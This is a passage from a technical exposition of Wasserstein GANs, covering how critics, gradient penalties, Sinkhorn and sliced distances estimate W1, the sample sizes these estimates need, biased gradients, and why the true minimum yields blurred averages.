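Here ‖∇f(x̂)‖ is the steepness of the critic at the point x̂, and λ is 10. To get each x̂, the algorithm draws a real image x, a generated image g(z) and a random number ε between 0 and 1, and sets x̂ = εx + (1 − ε)g(z), a point on the straight line between the two images. Gulrajani and colleagues kept five critic updates per round and used Adam with its main momentum term switched off.

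The penalty pushes the critic's slope toward exactly 1 because the best critic has that slope along the line between any two points that the best coupling pairs. Its score must rise by exactly the distance between the points, and its slope can't exceed 1 anywhere, so it can't be less than 1 on any part of the line. But nobody knows the best coupling during training, so the algorithm uses lines between random pairs, where the best critic may be flatter. A one-sided version of the penalty avoids this conflict by penalizing only slopes above 1. Gulrajani and colleagues preferred the two-sided version because it did slightly better in early trials, though they did not follow up those trials fully.

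The gradient penalty encourages the critic to stay within the Lipschitz limit but does not guarantee it. The critic's slope can exceed 1 if this widens the gap between its average scores for real and generated data by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty is also computed only at points sampled on lines between real and generated examples, so it does not directly limit the slope elsewhere.

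Spectral normalisation builds the limit into the network by dividing each weight matrix by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. If every layer stretches distances by a factor of at most 1, so does the whole network. The algorithm estimates the spectral norm by repeatedly multiplying a vector by the matrix and its transpose, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method as a way to stabilise discriminators that takes little computation, and reported images as good as or better than those from earlier stabilising methods.

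This guarantee reduces what the network can represent. In the worked example with outputs at 1 and 3, the best function, |x − 2|, had a gap of 1.5. Networks commonly use the ReLU operation, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The simplest ReLU network for this function adds ReLU(x − 2) and ReLU(2 − x), and both of its weight matrices have spectral norm √2. Normalising them halves the slope and lowers the estimate of W1 to 0.75. A variant avoids this loss by keeping the weight matrices orthonormal and sorting values within groups instead of setting negative ones to zero. Such networks are 1-Lipschitz and can approximate any 1-Lipschitz function.

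### How close critics come to W1

If a critic is 1-Lipschitz, the gap between its average outputs on the two distributions cannot exceed W1, apart from sampling error, because W1 is the largest gap any such function can produce. The critic's gap is therefore a lower bound on W1, but the limits on harmful outputs in the previous section need an upper bound. A small gap may mean that the two distributions are close, or that training has not produced a critic that separates them.

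Arjovsky and colleagues found that the critic's estimate fell as their generated bedroom images improved, and they used the estimate to monitor training. They did not claim that it was accurate. The unknown factor K prevents comparisons between estimates from different critics, and they wrote that a critic's limited capacity makes it hard to know how close the estimate is to W1.

Stanczuk, Etmann and colleagues (2021) tested the estimate in *Wasserstein GANs Work Because They Fail (to Approximate the Wasserstein Distance)*. They took two fixed sets of 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, and computed the exact distance between them as 41.21. They then trained a critic with the gradient penalty for 300,000 updates on batches of 64. Since the penalty does not hold the slope to 1, they divided the critic's gap by the steepest slope they found on the lines between images.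 The result was about ten times too small. Changing λ, the batch size, the learning rate and the architecture did not fix the error. The task is harder in real training because the generator keeps changing and the critic is usually updated ten times or fewer per round.

This test is hard for the critic because both sets consist of CIFAR-10 photographs, so the best critic may have to memorise which photograph belongs to which set. Telling photographs from poor imitations should be easier. A second test avoids this problem. Stanczuk and colleagues trained a full WGAN-GP on a two-dimensional mixture of eight clusters and computed the distance at each step using 1,000 samples from each distribution. At the end of training, this distance was 6.92 times higher than the critic's normalised loss, although the distance was small enough that part of it was sampling error.

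An error of this size matters for safety claims. In the earlier example, a W1 of 0.001 limited harmful outputs to 1%. If that W1 were an estimate and the true distance were 6.92 times as large, the limit would be 6.9%. The developer cannot guard against this by multiplying the estimate by 6.92, because the factor will differ for another model.

The gradient needs a different test because it may not exist for finite sets of images. Korotin, Kolesov and Burnaev (2022), in *Kantorovich Strikes Back! Wasserstein GANs are not Optimal Transport?*, built pairs of continuous distributions with a known distance and gradient. They started with a function of slope 1, formed by taking the lowest of several cones at each point, with the cones' tips placed at random. They then moved each image part of the way straight down its cone. The function falls by exactly the distance the image moves, so its gap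 equals the average distance moved. By the duality argument, both the function and the plan are therefore optimal. They made the starting images by adding a little noise to the output of generators trained on CIFAR-10 and on CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces.

The critics had access only to samples from each pair. The next table gives their estimates of W1, without division by the slope. The last column compares the critic's gradient with the true one, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means no relation. The method in the bottom row trains a network to move images directly and derives the gradient from the moves, so it is not a critic in the usual sense.

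| Method | CIFAR-10, 1 cone | CIFAR-10, 16 cones | Faces, 1 cone | Faces, 16 cones | Agreement of gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True W1 | 29.7 | 18.8 | 58.2 | 29.8 | 1 |
| Weight clipping | far above 100 | far above 100 | far above 100 | far above 100 | 0.25–0.48 |
| Gradient penalty | 66.3 | 36.2 | 212.1 | 64.4 | 0.92–0.96 |
| Spectral normalisation | 20.4 | 13.3 | 178.8 | 78.8 | 0.35–0.42 |
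| Trained transport map | 24.3 | 23.5 | 37.9 | 41.2 | 0.91–0.97 |

No method estimates W1 reliably, but the gradient penalty gives nearly the right direction for reducing it. Korotin and colleagues conclude that such critics estimate W1 poorly but can still help to minimise it. The transport map method has the smallest errors overall, but it is awkward to use inside a GAN because each estimate already requires training two networks against each other, and the generator adds a third.

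With spectral normalisation, the critic estimated a distance of 178.8 on faces, where the true distance is 58.2. A 1-Lipschitz critic cannot exceed the true distance, so this critic must have had a larger Lipschitz constant. This is probably because common implementations normalise the weight matrix of a convolutional layer, and the layer can stretch an image by more than the norm of that matrix. The guarantee holds with a constant of 1 for fully connected layers, but with a larger constant for many image networks.

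For critics trained with the gradient penalty on simpler data in 128 dimensions, agreement with the true gradient fell from 0.92 with 4 cones to 0.56 with 256. Korotin and colleagues trained the critics for thousands of steps on fixed distributions, until this agreement stopped improving, but did not measure how well a critic follows the true gradient while a generator is learning.

### What the gradient penalty computes

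The gradient penalty's overestimates have a simple cause. Take the best 1-Lipschitz function and multiply it by a number s greater than 1. Its gap grows to s·W1. Its slope is now at most s, so the one-sided penalty is at most λ(s − 1)². The critic's objective, the gap minus the penalty, is therefore at least

s·W1 − λ(s − 1)².

This is largest at s = 1 + W1/(2λ), where it equals W1 + W1²/(4λ). The critic can therefore always increase its objective by exceeding the Lipschitz limit, and the gain is larger when the distributions are further apart.

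The raw gap of this steeper function is W1 + W1²/(2λ). With λ = 10, which Korotin and colleagues used, the formula predicts 74, 37, 228 and 74 for the four pairs in the table, in order. The trained critics gave 66, 36, 212 and 64. The calculation also works for the two-sided penalty here, because the benchmark's functions have slope 1 almost everywhere. Most of the error therefore comes from scaling all the critic's scores by the same factor, which leaves the direction of the gradient unchanged. The relative excess would shrink as the generator improved, to a predicted 5% at a distance of 1. It also depends on units, so multiplying all pixel values by ten without changing λ makes it ten times larger.

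Milne and Nachman (2021), in *Wasserstein GANs with Gradient Penalty Compute Congested Transport*, identify exactly what the one-sided penalty computes. In ordinary transport, the cost of moving a unit of probability depends only on how far it goes. In congested transport it also depends on the traffic along the way, as in a busy city. An amount of traffic i through a point x costs

i + i²/(2λσ(x)),

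where σ(x) is the density of the points at which the algorithm samples the penalty, and λ is twice the λ in the formula for WGAN-GP. The term i alone would give W1. The squared term makes crowded routes expensive, especially where σ is small, so Milne and Nachman compare σ to a local speed limit.

If both distributions have bounded densities on a bounded convex region, the critic's best objective provably equals the lowest congested cost. This cost exceeds W1 unless the two distributions are equal. The excess is at least a constant times W1²/λ, so it shrinks no faster than 1/λ as the penalty weight λ grows. This theorem does not cover the more common two-sided penalty, although other results give bounds for it.

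The congested cost is zero when the distributions are equal, so it has the same minimum as W1. It is also an upper bound on W1, which a safety argument needs. But the theorem applies to the maximum of the critic's objective, computed with exact averages and no limit on what the critic can represent. A trained critic's objective may fall so far below this maximum that it is no longer an upper bound on W1.

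The penalty also changes how far each image moves. The best critic for W1 has slope 1 wherever probability moves. With the penalty, the slope there is 1 plus the traffic divided by λσ, so images on busy routes get a stronger push. Milne and Nachman suggest that this may speed up training, and that penalising congestion may discourage a generator from producing the same image repeatedly, since that would send much of the probability to one place. They offer both ideas as intuition, without proof.

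### The regularisation explanation

If critics estimate W1 so poorly, WGAN-GP may succeed for another reason, such as regularisation. A discriminator with limited slope may give the generator smoother, more useful gradients whatever loss it trains with. Fedus and colleagues tested this by adding gradient penalties to an ordinary GAN. According to the survey *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)* (2018), one of these was the penalty from WGAN-GP, with the discriminator's D in place of f. D is a probability, and the theory of the Jensen–Shannon divergence gives no reason for D's slope to be 1, but the penalties helped as much as they do in a WGAN. Stanczuk and colleagues found the same pattern on their eight clusters, where a network that was 1-Lipschitz by construction improved both a WGAN and an ordinary GAN, although the ordinary GAN's loss has no theoretical connection to Lipschitz functions.

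Tuning is another candidate. In *Are GANs Created Equal?*, Lucic, Kurach and colleagues (2017) compared different kinds of GAN and found that most reached similar scores with enough tuning and random restarts. None consistently beat the original GAN with the −log D loss. According to Stanczuk and colleagues, the comparison covered seven kinds of GAN on four image collections, with 100 randomly chosen configurations for each kind.

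These results fit with the strongest evidence for WGAN-GP, which concerns ease of training. Gulrajani and colleagues drew 200 network architectures at random and trained each one both as a WGAN-GP and as an ordinary GAN. They counted a run as successful if its Inception score, which uses an image classifier to measure how recognisable and varied the images are, exceeded a threshold. At a threshold of 5, WGAN-GP alone succeeded on 147 architectures, both methods on 42, neither on 11, and the ordinary GAN alone on none. With equivalent architectures that both methods could train, however, the image quality was comparable. Because the methods differed in both the loss and the penalty, the experiment can't show which difference made training easier.

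In the benchmark, the gradients of the gradient penalty critic agreed with the true gradient far more than those of critics trained with weight clipping or spectral normalisation, which also limit the slope, so regularisation does not fully explain the results. A generator that follows a WGAN-GP critic may therefore reduce W1 to some extent, even if the critic's estimate of the distance is wrong. It is doubtful that this explains the quality of the images, because Stanczuk and colleagues got blurred faces from a critic that estimated the distance between batches more accurately. Their WGAN-GP produced realistic faces, but its loss did not fall as the faces improved, unlike the losses that Arjovsky and colleagues had used to monitor training.

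Diffusion models have since replaced GANs as the usual image generators, but adversarial losses remained in use in 2025 and 2026, mostly as one part of a larger training objective. Developers use them to sharpen the output of the autoencoders that compress images for diffusion models, to make compressed or synthetic speech sound natural, and to train versions of diffusion models that need only one or a few steps per image. The discriminators typically classify samples as real or generated rather than estimate W1, though many systems still use a gradient penalty or spectral normalisation.

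## Computing the distance from samples

A developer can also compute a Wasserstein distance without a critic, by drawing a batch of real samples and a batch of generated ones and finding how to move one batch onto the other with the least total movement. This batch distance has none of the critic's errors, but it still differs from the distance between the two underlying distributions, because two batches from the same distribution can lie far apart.

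### The exact batch distance

Suppose each batch has n points, and let C_ij be the ground cost between generated point i and real point j. A transport plan is a table of n² non-negative numbers in which every row and every column adds up to 1/n. Its average cost is the sum of its entries, each multiplied by the corresponding C_ij. Finding the plan with the lowest average cost is a linear program, since the cost and the constraints are linear in the entries, and standard solvers find the exact minimum.

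The optimal transport plan also provides a gradient for the generator. If the plan pairs the points one to one, W1 between the batches falls fastest when each generated point moves straight towards its partner. The chain rule converts these moves into changes to the generator's parameters, so the batch distance can serve as a training loss.

The main obstacle is the size of the table. Stanczuk and colleagues tested their critic on two sets of 10,000 photographs, which need a table with 100 million entries. In *Conditional Hardness of Earth Mover Distance*, Rohatgi (2019) reports that all known exact algorithms take time at least proportional to n². Rohatgi also proves that a substantially faster one, taking time n^1.99 for example, would refute the Orthogonal Vectors Conjecture, even if it worked only for points whose dimension grows extremely slowly with n. The conjecture is about searching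 two lists of vectors of zeros and ones for a pair, one from each list, that never have a one in the same position. It says that no algorithm is much faster than trying every pair.

The evidence for this conjecture is weaker than it was in 2019. Its support came from the Strong Exponential Time Hypothesis, which implies it, but algorithms from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted that hypothesis in October 2026. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (Chukhin, 2026) explains that the implication runs only one way, so refuting the hypothesis does not refute the conjecture. The new algorithms are not known to find orthogonal vectors any faster, and the conjecture remains open. Chukhin proves a version of it for circuits with a fixed number of layers, a much weaker model than a general computer. Rohatgi's theorem is still valid, but a faster exact algorithm would now be less surprising.

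### Sinkhorn's algorithm

A small change to the problem makes it much easier to solve. The Sinkhorn distance adds a penalty to the cost of a plan:

W_ε(P, Q) = the minimum, over all couplings γ of P and Q, of (the average cost under γ) + ε · KL(γ, independent pairing).

The penalty, weighted by ε, is zero if the plan pairs points independently and grows as the pairing becomes more definite. For two batches of n equally weighted points, setting the derivatives to zero shows that the best plan has entries of the form u_i · exp(−C_ij/ε) · v_j. This leaves one unknown factor u_i for each row and one v_j for each column, so there are 2n unknowns instead of n².

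Sinkhorn's algorithm finds these factors in four steps:

1. Fill the table with the numbers exp(−C_ij/ε).
2. Multiply each row by whatever number gives it the right total.
3. Do the same for each column, which spoils the row totals slightly.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until both sets of totals are right.

Take the example from the first section, in which the generator outputs 1 or 3 and the target is 0 or 5. The four costs are 1 (from 1 to 0), 4 (from 1 to 5), 3 (from 3 to 0) and 2 (from 3 to 5), and every row and column should add up to ½. With ε = 1, the algorithm gives:

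| Step | 1 to 0 | 1 to 5 | 3 to 0 | 3 to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.368 | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.135 |
| Scale rows | 0.476 | 0.024 | 0.134 | 0.366 |
| Scale columns | 0.390 | 0.030 | 0.110 | 0.470 |
| Scale rows | 0.464 | 0.036 | 0.095 | 0.405 |
| Scale columns | 0.415 | 0.041 | 0.085 | 0.459 |
| Limit | 0.440 | 0.060 | 0.060 | 0.440 |

After the first row scaling, for example, the two columns add up to 0.611 and 0.389, so the algorithm multiplies the first by 0.5/0.611 and the second by 0.5/0.389. The limit can also be calculated directly, because scaling a row or column never changes the product of the first and last entries divided by the product of the middle two, which is e⁴. If the first and last entries of the limit are a and the others are ½ − a, then a/(½ − a) = e², so a = 0.440.

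The optimal plan sends every 1 to 0 and every 3 to 5. Sinkhorn's plan sends 12% of the probability from 1 to 5 or from 3 to 0, so the average distance moved is 1.74 instead of 1.5. A smaller ε gives a better plan but slows the algorithm down. Near convergence, each round of row and column scaling multiplies the remaining error by about 0.58 if ε = 1, and by about 0.93 if ε = 0.5.

Every step is a simple matrix operation, which graphics processors perform quickly. The result varies smoothly with the positions of the points, so it can serve as a training loss or, in some methods for language models, as a penalty.

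### Correcting the entropy bias

The penalty spreads each generated point's probability over several real points, so the loss pulls the point towards all of them at once. Suppose the target is −1 or 1 with equal probability, the generator outputs −θ or θ with equal probability, and the ground cost is the squared distance. The generator matches the target when θ = 1, but the Sinkhorn distance is lowest at the largest solution of θ = tanh(2θ/ε), which is about 0.96 for ε = 1. For ε = 2 or more, the only solution is θ = 0, so the generator that minimizes the distance always outputs the target's average.

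The Sinkhorn distance from a distribution to itself is not zero, and the Sinkhorn divergence corrects for this:

S_ε(P, Q) = W_ε(P, Q) − ½ W_ε(P, P) − ½ W_ε(Q, Q).

It is zero when P equals Q, and with the usual ground costs it is positive otherwise. In the example with θ, this moves the minimum back to 1 for every ε. For the generator with outputs 1 and 3, where W1 is 1.5, the values are:

| ε | Average cost of the plan | Sinkhorn distance | Sinkhorn divergence |
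|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.50 | 1.57 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 1.74 | 2.07 | 1.44 |
| 10 | 2.40 | 2.45 | 0.88 |
| Towards infinity | 2.50 | 2.50 | 0.75 |

Once its row and column totals are right, Sinkhorn's plan is a coupling, so the average distance it moves mass is never below W1 between the two batches. The Sinkhorn distance is higher still, so both are upper bounds on the batch distance, the kind of bound the margin argument needs. The Sinkhorn divergence is a better training loss, but it is not an upper bound, since it falls below 1.5 in the table.

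As ε grows, the plan approaches independent pairing, and the divergence approaches half of the energy distance. With X and X′ drawn independently from P, and Y and Y′ from Q, the energy distance is

2 · (average of d(X, Y)) − (average of d(X, X′)) − (average of d(Y, Y′)).

If d is the straight-line distance, the energy distance is also zero only when the two distributions are equal, but a small energy distance guarantees less than a small W1 does. For outputs on an interval of length 1, W1 is at most the square root of half the energy distance. An energy distance of 0.000002 therefore allows W1 to be as large as 0.001.

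### The sliced distance

On a line, sorting the values in both batches is enough to find the best plan. The sliced Wasserstein distance uses this fact in higher dimensions. The algorithm picks a random direction, projects every point of both batches onto it, sorts the two lists of numbers, and averages the differences between numbers of equal rank. It repeats these steps for many directions and averages the results. Sorting n numbers takes about n log n steps, far fewer than n² for large batches.

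For example, suppose one batch contains the points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) and the other contains (0, 1) and (0, −1). Either pairing moves each point by √2, so W1 is about 1.41. Projected onto the horizontal axis, the first batch becomes 1 and −1 and the second becomes 0 and 0, so the distance is 1. Projected onto a diagonal, both batches become 0.71 and −0.71, so the distance is 0. The average distance over all directions is about 0.53.

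Projecting two points onto a line never increases the distance between them, so the sliced distance, like the gap of a 1-Lipschitz critic, is only a lower bound on W1. Because it averages over all directions, it is zero only when the two distributions are equal. But a finite set of directions can miss a difference, as the diagonal does here.

The gap between W1 and the sliced distance widens with the dimension, because in high dimensions a random direction is nearly perpendicular to any given one. A CIFAR-10 colour image consists of 3,072 numbers. If a generator reproduces the target perfectly except that it shifts every image by a distance of 1 in the same direction, W1 is 1 but the sliced distance is about 0.014.

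### How many samples the distance needs

All of these methods compare two batches of samples. To draw conclusions about the distributions themselves, a developer needs to know how fast a batch comes to resemble its distribution as the batch grows. According to *Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures* (Weed and Bach, 2017), the expected W1 between a distribution and n samples from it shrinks in proportion to n^(−1/d) if the distribution has a density on a bounded region of d > 2 dimensions. Halving this distance takes 2^d times as many samples, or about a million times as many in 20 dimensions.

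A volume calculation explains this. Take the uniform distribution on a cube with side length 1 in 20 dimensions. A ball of radius r has a volume of about 0.026·r²⁰, so balls of radius 0.7 around 10,000 samples fill at most 21% of the cube. At least 79% of the probability therefore lies more than 0.7 from every sample, and W1 is at least 0.55. With 10²⁰ samples, balls of radius 0.1 fill at most 2.6% of the cube, so nearly all of the probability still lies more than 0.1 from every sample. The calculation does not depend on the samples being random, so choosing the points more cleverly would not help.

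Photographs have thousands of dimensions, but they seem to lie close to a surface of much lower dimension. Covering a k-dimensional surface with balls of radius r takes about r^(−k) balls, however many pixels the images have. Weed and Bach prove that the rate at which the error shrinks as samples are added depends on an intrinsic dimension of this kind. They also show that the error can shrink much faster at first than it does later. For example, data along a slightly thickened line behave like one-dimensional data until the gaps between samples are about as small as the line's thickness.

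A finite list of possible outputs has dimension zero. Singh and Póczos (2018), in *Minimax Rates of Distribution Estimation in Wasserstein Distance*, give an error of order √(k/n) for estimating a distribution on k points from n samples. This helps little with texts, because k is then the number of possible texts, which is far larger than any sample.

The intrinsic dimension of familiar image collections is still too high to compute the distance accurately from samples. Stanczuk and colleagues cite estimates of around 20 for CIFAR-10 and for the celebrity faces in CelebA. They therefore drew pairs of batches from a single 20-dimensional normal distribution and computed the exact distance between the batches. The true distance is zero, but the computed distance was still far from zero with 10,000 samples in each batch. They fitted a straight line to the results on logarithmic scales and extended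 it to estimate that an error of 0.1 takes more than 10²⁰ samples and an error of 0.01 more than 10⁴⁰. The line extends far beyond the data, but the calculation for the cube gives a similar answer without extrapolation.

One advantage of the exact batch distance over a critic is that it overestimates W1 on average. For the 1-Lipschitz function whose mean differs most between the two distributions, the average difference between random batches equals W1, and the distance between any two batches is at least the difference for those batches. Replacing one sample changes the batch distance by at most D/n, where D is the largest possible distance between two outputs, so the batch distance is rarely far from its average. By McDiarmid's inequality, with 10,000 independent samples on each side, W1 is at most the observed distance plus 0.027·D with a probability of 99.9%. This bound requires real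 samples that were not used in training.

This is an upper bound, but it cannot be small in high dimensions. In the 20-dimensional cube, even a perfect generator would have an average batch distance of at least 0.55 with 10,000 samples. The bound on harmful outputs is W1/r for a margin of r, so it would typically exceed 100% for any margin below 0.55.

The smoothed distances need far fewer samples. The error of the sliced distance is of order 1/√n for bounded outputs in any dimension, because each projection is one-dimensional. For the Sinkhorn divergence, Stanczuk and colleagues repeated their experiment with ε = 100 and got values close to zero with only 500 samples. However, two points from their normal distribution are typically about 6 apart, so with ε = 100 the plan pairs points almost independently, and the experiment tests the energy distance more than W1. A smaller ε brings the divergence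 closer to W1 but requires more samples.

### Biased gradients

Neural networks usually learn from many small batches, and errors in the gradients from individual batches do little harm if they average out. Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017) show in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients* that these errors do not average out for the Wasserstein distance. Their example is a biased coin that shows 1 with probability 0.6 and 0 otherwise. The model has one parameter, q, which is the probability it assigns to 1. The true W1 is |0.6 − q|, which is smallest at q = 0.6.

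Now suppose that training uses one real toss at a time. If the toss is 1, moving the model's distribution onto it costs 1 − q, because the model's zeros must all move by 1. If the toss is 0, the cost is q. The expected loss is

0.6·(1 − q) + 0.4·q = 0.6 − 0.2q.

This is a straight line with its minimum at q = 1. The correct model, q = 0.6, has an expected loss of 0.48, while a model that always outputs 1 has a loss of 0.40. The slope is −0.2 for every q, so gradient descent keeps increasing q even after it passes 0.6, and smaller steps or longer training would not prevent this.

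Larger batches reduce the error. With m tosses per batch, the loss is the distance between q and the share of ones in the batch. The expected loss is lowest when q is the median of that share, but the correct q is its mean. With six tosses the median is 2/3, and in general it is within 1/m of the mean. Bellemare and colleagues prove that for a fixed model and target, the gradient's bias vanishes as the batch grows. They also prove that no batch size is large enough for every case, because for each m some coin and model give a bias of at least 0.27, when the true gradient is 1 or −1. The error affects rare outcomes most. For example, with five tosses per batch, a coin that shows 1 with a probability of 0.9 leads to a model that never outputs 0.

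Batches of one are common because the training data usually contain only one correct output for each input. If the output is a number, the expected loss for an input is then lowest when the network puts all its probability on the median answer, so training does not reward it for expressing uncertainty. Bellemare and colleagues tested this kind of case by training a network to predict a probability distribution over a song's year, from 1922 to 2011. Training on the Wasserstein distance to the one known year gave significantly worse predictions than training on the Cramér distance, which they propose as a replacement. Training on the Cramér distance even gave a lower Wasserstein loss on new songs.

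For distributions over numbers, the Cramér distance is half of the energy distance, the limit of the Sinkhorn divergence for large ε. For the coin, it equals (0.6 − q)². When the loss is computed from one toss at a time, its expected value is 0.6·(1 − q)² + 0.4·q², which is lowest at q = 0.6 and has the same gradient as the true distance for every q. Like the Sinkhorn divergence, the Cramér distance is easier to estimate than W1 but gives a weaker guarantee about W1.

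Whether the bias matters for a Wasserstein GAN depends on how its critic learns. *Demystifying MMD GANs* shows that a fixed critic gives the generator an unbiased gradient, but that training the critic on samples makes the generator's gradient biased. A WGAN critic learns from many batches during training, so the single-toss calculation does not apply to it directly. Bellemare and colleagues conjecture that some bias remains whenever the critic learns from a fixed number of samples.

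### Faster rates for smooth targets

The slow rate n^(−1/d) is unavoidable if the developer assumes almost nothing about the target. Singh and Póczos prove that in this case the empirical distribution, a plain copy of the data, is typically as close to the target as any method can get, up to a constant factor. A method can do better only if the target has structure it can exploit.

Stéphanovitch, Aamari and Levrard (2023), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks Are Minimax Optimal Distribution Estimators*, assume that the target is smooth. In their model, a smooth map turns d random numbers into an output with p coordinates, so the data lie on a d-dimensional sheet. A number β describes the smoothness; roughly, the map has β + 1 bounded derivatives. They prove that a WGAN-type estimator then has an expected W1 error of order

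n^(−(β+1)/(2β+d)),

apart from logarithmic factors, for d of at least 2. This is the minimax rate, which means that no method has a faster rate in the worst case over all targets of this kind. For d = 20, smoothness makes a large difference:

| Smoothness | Error shrinks like | Extra data for a tenfold smaller error |
|---|---|---|
| None assumed | n^(−1/20) | 10²⁰ times as much |
| β = 1 | n^(−1/11) | 10¹¹ times as much |
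| β = 5 | n^(−1/5) | 100,000 times as much |
| β = 20 | n^(−7/20) | about 720 times as much |

With enough data, the generator is therefore closer to the target than its training data are. A developer who checked it by computing the exact distance between a generated batch and a real one might not notice, because that distance would still shrink only like n^(−1/d).

The theorem also gives a reason to avoid a perfect critic. A critic that can represent every 1-Lipschitz function distinguishes the training samples from the smooth distribution they were drawn from, so it pulls the generator towards the samples, and the error returns to the slower n^(−1/d) rate. Stéphanovitch and colleagues restrict the critic to smoother functions, which cannot detect this difference. They then prove that if such functions barely distinguish two sufficiently regular distributions, 1-Lipschitz functions barely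 distinguish them either, so the generator still ends up close to the target in W1. They see this as a theoretical explanation for why WGANs work even though, as Stanczuk and colleagues found, their critics estimate W1 badly. The explanation applies only to critics whose estimates are bad because they overlook fine detail.

The bound assumes that the sheet is in one piece, that it has no edges or self-crossings, and that the density on it stays above a fixed minimum. Data in separate clusters, such as photographs of cats and of cars with nothing in between, fail the first requirement. The constants in the bound depend on d, p and β, so a developer cannot work out the size of the error for a given dataset from the rate alone.

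The assumptions about optimisation are stronger still. The theorem assumes that training finds exactly the generator with the lowest loss when the critic is the best in its class. It does not show that gradient descent finds this generator. Stéphanovitch and colleagues call their networks tractable because a computer could in principle evaluate them, but they leave experiments to later work. Their critic is a sum of wavelets (small localised waves), and the number of wavelets grows roughly like n^(p/(2β+d)) when β + 1 is below d/2. For 50,000 images with p = 3,072, d = 20 and β = 5, that is more than 10⁴⁸⁰ adjustable coefficients.

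Yang and E (2021), in *Generalization Error of GAN from the Discriminator's Perspective*, follow the training process in a simplified GAN whose critic is a weighted sum of random features and is always optimal. Their bound on the W2 error after training for a time t is the sum of a term that shrinks like 1/√t as the model fits the data and a term that grows like t/√n as it fits random variation in the n samples. Stopping when t is about n^(1/3) balances the two terms and gives an error of order n^(−1/6), where the exponent does not depend on the dimension. If training continues indefinitely, the model converges to the empirical distribution and loses this dimension-independent rate.

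This result requires the difference between the target density and the starting density to be smooth in a sense set by the critic's features. It also assumes that training adjusts the density at every point directly, without a generator network. This makes the loss convex, which rules out the poor local minima where gradient descent can get stuck when training a real generator.

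## What the minimum looks like: averages, copies and the choice of ground cost

When a generator reaches the lowest Wasserstein distance available to it, the quality of its outputs depends on the ground cost. For images, this cost is usually the straight-line distance between two lists of pixel values. The minimum is then often a set of blurred averages, or a copy of the training data if the generator can produce enough different images. Successful image generators produce neither, so they must be minimising something other than this distance.

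### Averages that score better than real images

An image close to the average of the data can be nearer to every real image than most real images are to each other. Suppose every real image is black (0) except for one white pixel (1), which is equally likely to be at any of 10,000 positions. Two real images with white pixels in different positions differ in two pixels, so the Euclidean distance between them is √2 (about 1.41). An all-black image differs from each real image in only one pixel, so its distance from each is 1.

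Two batches of 64 real images have hardly any white pixels in the same positions, so the distance between the batches is about 1.4. The distance from a real batch to 64 all-black images is 1. A generator trained on this loss therefore gets a lower loss by leaving out the white pixel than by placing it at random, as in the real images. The ranking reverses only when each batch contains several thousand images, because enough white pixels then match in position between the batches.

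Photographs of faces have many details of this kind, such as the position of a strand of hair. Stanczuk and colleagues took three fixed batches, one of real faces, one that repeated the average face, and one of centroids from geometric k-medians clustering. They computed each one's average distance from 100 random batches of real faces in CelebA. The real faces were the furthest away, while the repeated average face scored 47.91 and the centroids scored 39.44. On average, a perfect generator would therefore have a higher loss than one that always produced the same blurred face. They also found that, for a normal distribution in more than about 15 dimensions, a batch that repeated the mean was closer to a random batch than another random batch was.

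Geometric k-medians clustering chooses k images, the centroids, to minimise the average distance from a training image to its nearest centroid. Stanczuk and colleagues prove that no distribution on k images is closer to the training data in W1 than these centroids, each weighted by its share of the training images. For any fixed set of k images, the optimal transport plan moves each training image to the nearest one, so the smallest possible W1 is the same average distance that the clustering minimises. The centroids look blurred because each lies in the middle of a group of different faces.

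### A more accurate critic with worse images

If training on the batch distance favours averages, a critic that estimates this distance well should produce blurred images. Mallasto, Montúfar and Gerolin (2019), in *How Well Do WGANs Estimate the Wasserstein Metric?*, tested a critic of this kind. It uses the dual with two functions, f and g, where f(x) + g(y) can never exceed d(x, y). A network supplies f at the real images x, and the algorithm computes g at each generated image y as

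g(y) = the minimum, over the real images x in the batch, of d(x, y) − f(x).

This step, called the c-transform, gives the largest g that the constraint allows, so the network needs no Lipschitz limit. For any f, the average of f over the real batch plus the average of g over the generated batch is at most the batch distance, and training raises this sum towards that distance.

Mallasto and colleagues found that the c-transform estimated the distance between batches more accurately than weight clipping or the gradient penalty did, but did not produce the best images. Stanczuk and colleagues repeated the experiment on CelebA at a higher resolution, with networks based on the StyleGAN image generator. The c-transform followed the batch distance very closely and produced blurred faces that looked much like k-medians centroids, while the gradient penalty produced realistic faces.

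Small batches are not the only cause of the blur. Stanczuk and colleagues also trained generators on the exact Sinkhorn divergence between batches, with ε from 0.01 to 100, and used a smoothed c-transform with ε = 1,000. All of these gave blurred faces. For large ε, the divergence is close to half the energy distance, which is lowest at the target and has almost no false minimum like the one in the white-pixel example, so something else must cause the blur there.

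Stanczuk and colleagues blame the pixel distance. In their examples from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images, a slightly altered photograph is further from the original in pixel distance than a picture of something else is. Changing the lighting on a face, for example, changes nearly every pixel, while removing the fine texture of the skin changes the pixel values little, although a viewer notices it at once. They conclude that WGANs work because they fail to approximate the Wasserstein distance.

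### The exact minimum for a limited generator

The distance between continuous distributions of images is too hard to compute, so these experiments could not show how close a successful GAN comes to the minimum. In *Do WGANs Succeed Because They Minimize the Wasserstein Distance?*, Elnekave and Weiss (2025) avoided the problem by drawing the generator's noise from a fixed list of M vectors. Such a generator can produce at most M images, so a linear program can compute its exact W1 distance from N training images. When M was large enough, the images looked as good as those the same networks produced from continuous noise.

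If M = N, or M is a multiple of N, the best generator copies the training images and reaches a W1 of zero. If M is smaller than N, Elnekave and Weiss prove that at any local minimum each generated image x is a weighted average of training images y_j:

x = the sum over j of w_j · y_j,

where w_j is proportional to the probability that the optimal plan moves between x and y_j, divided by the distance between them. The weights are positive and add up to 1. Each generated image carries probability 1/M and each training image can supply at most 1/N of it, so at least N/M training images enter each average.

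The proof sets the gradient of W1 to zero, but this gradient doesn't exist when a generated image is identical to a training image that the plan pairs it with. For example, the best single output for the numbers 0, 1 and 10 is 1, which is a copy. This exception is unlikely for photographs, because one photograph would have to lie very near the centre of its group.

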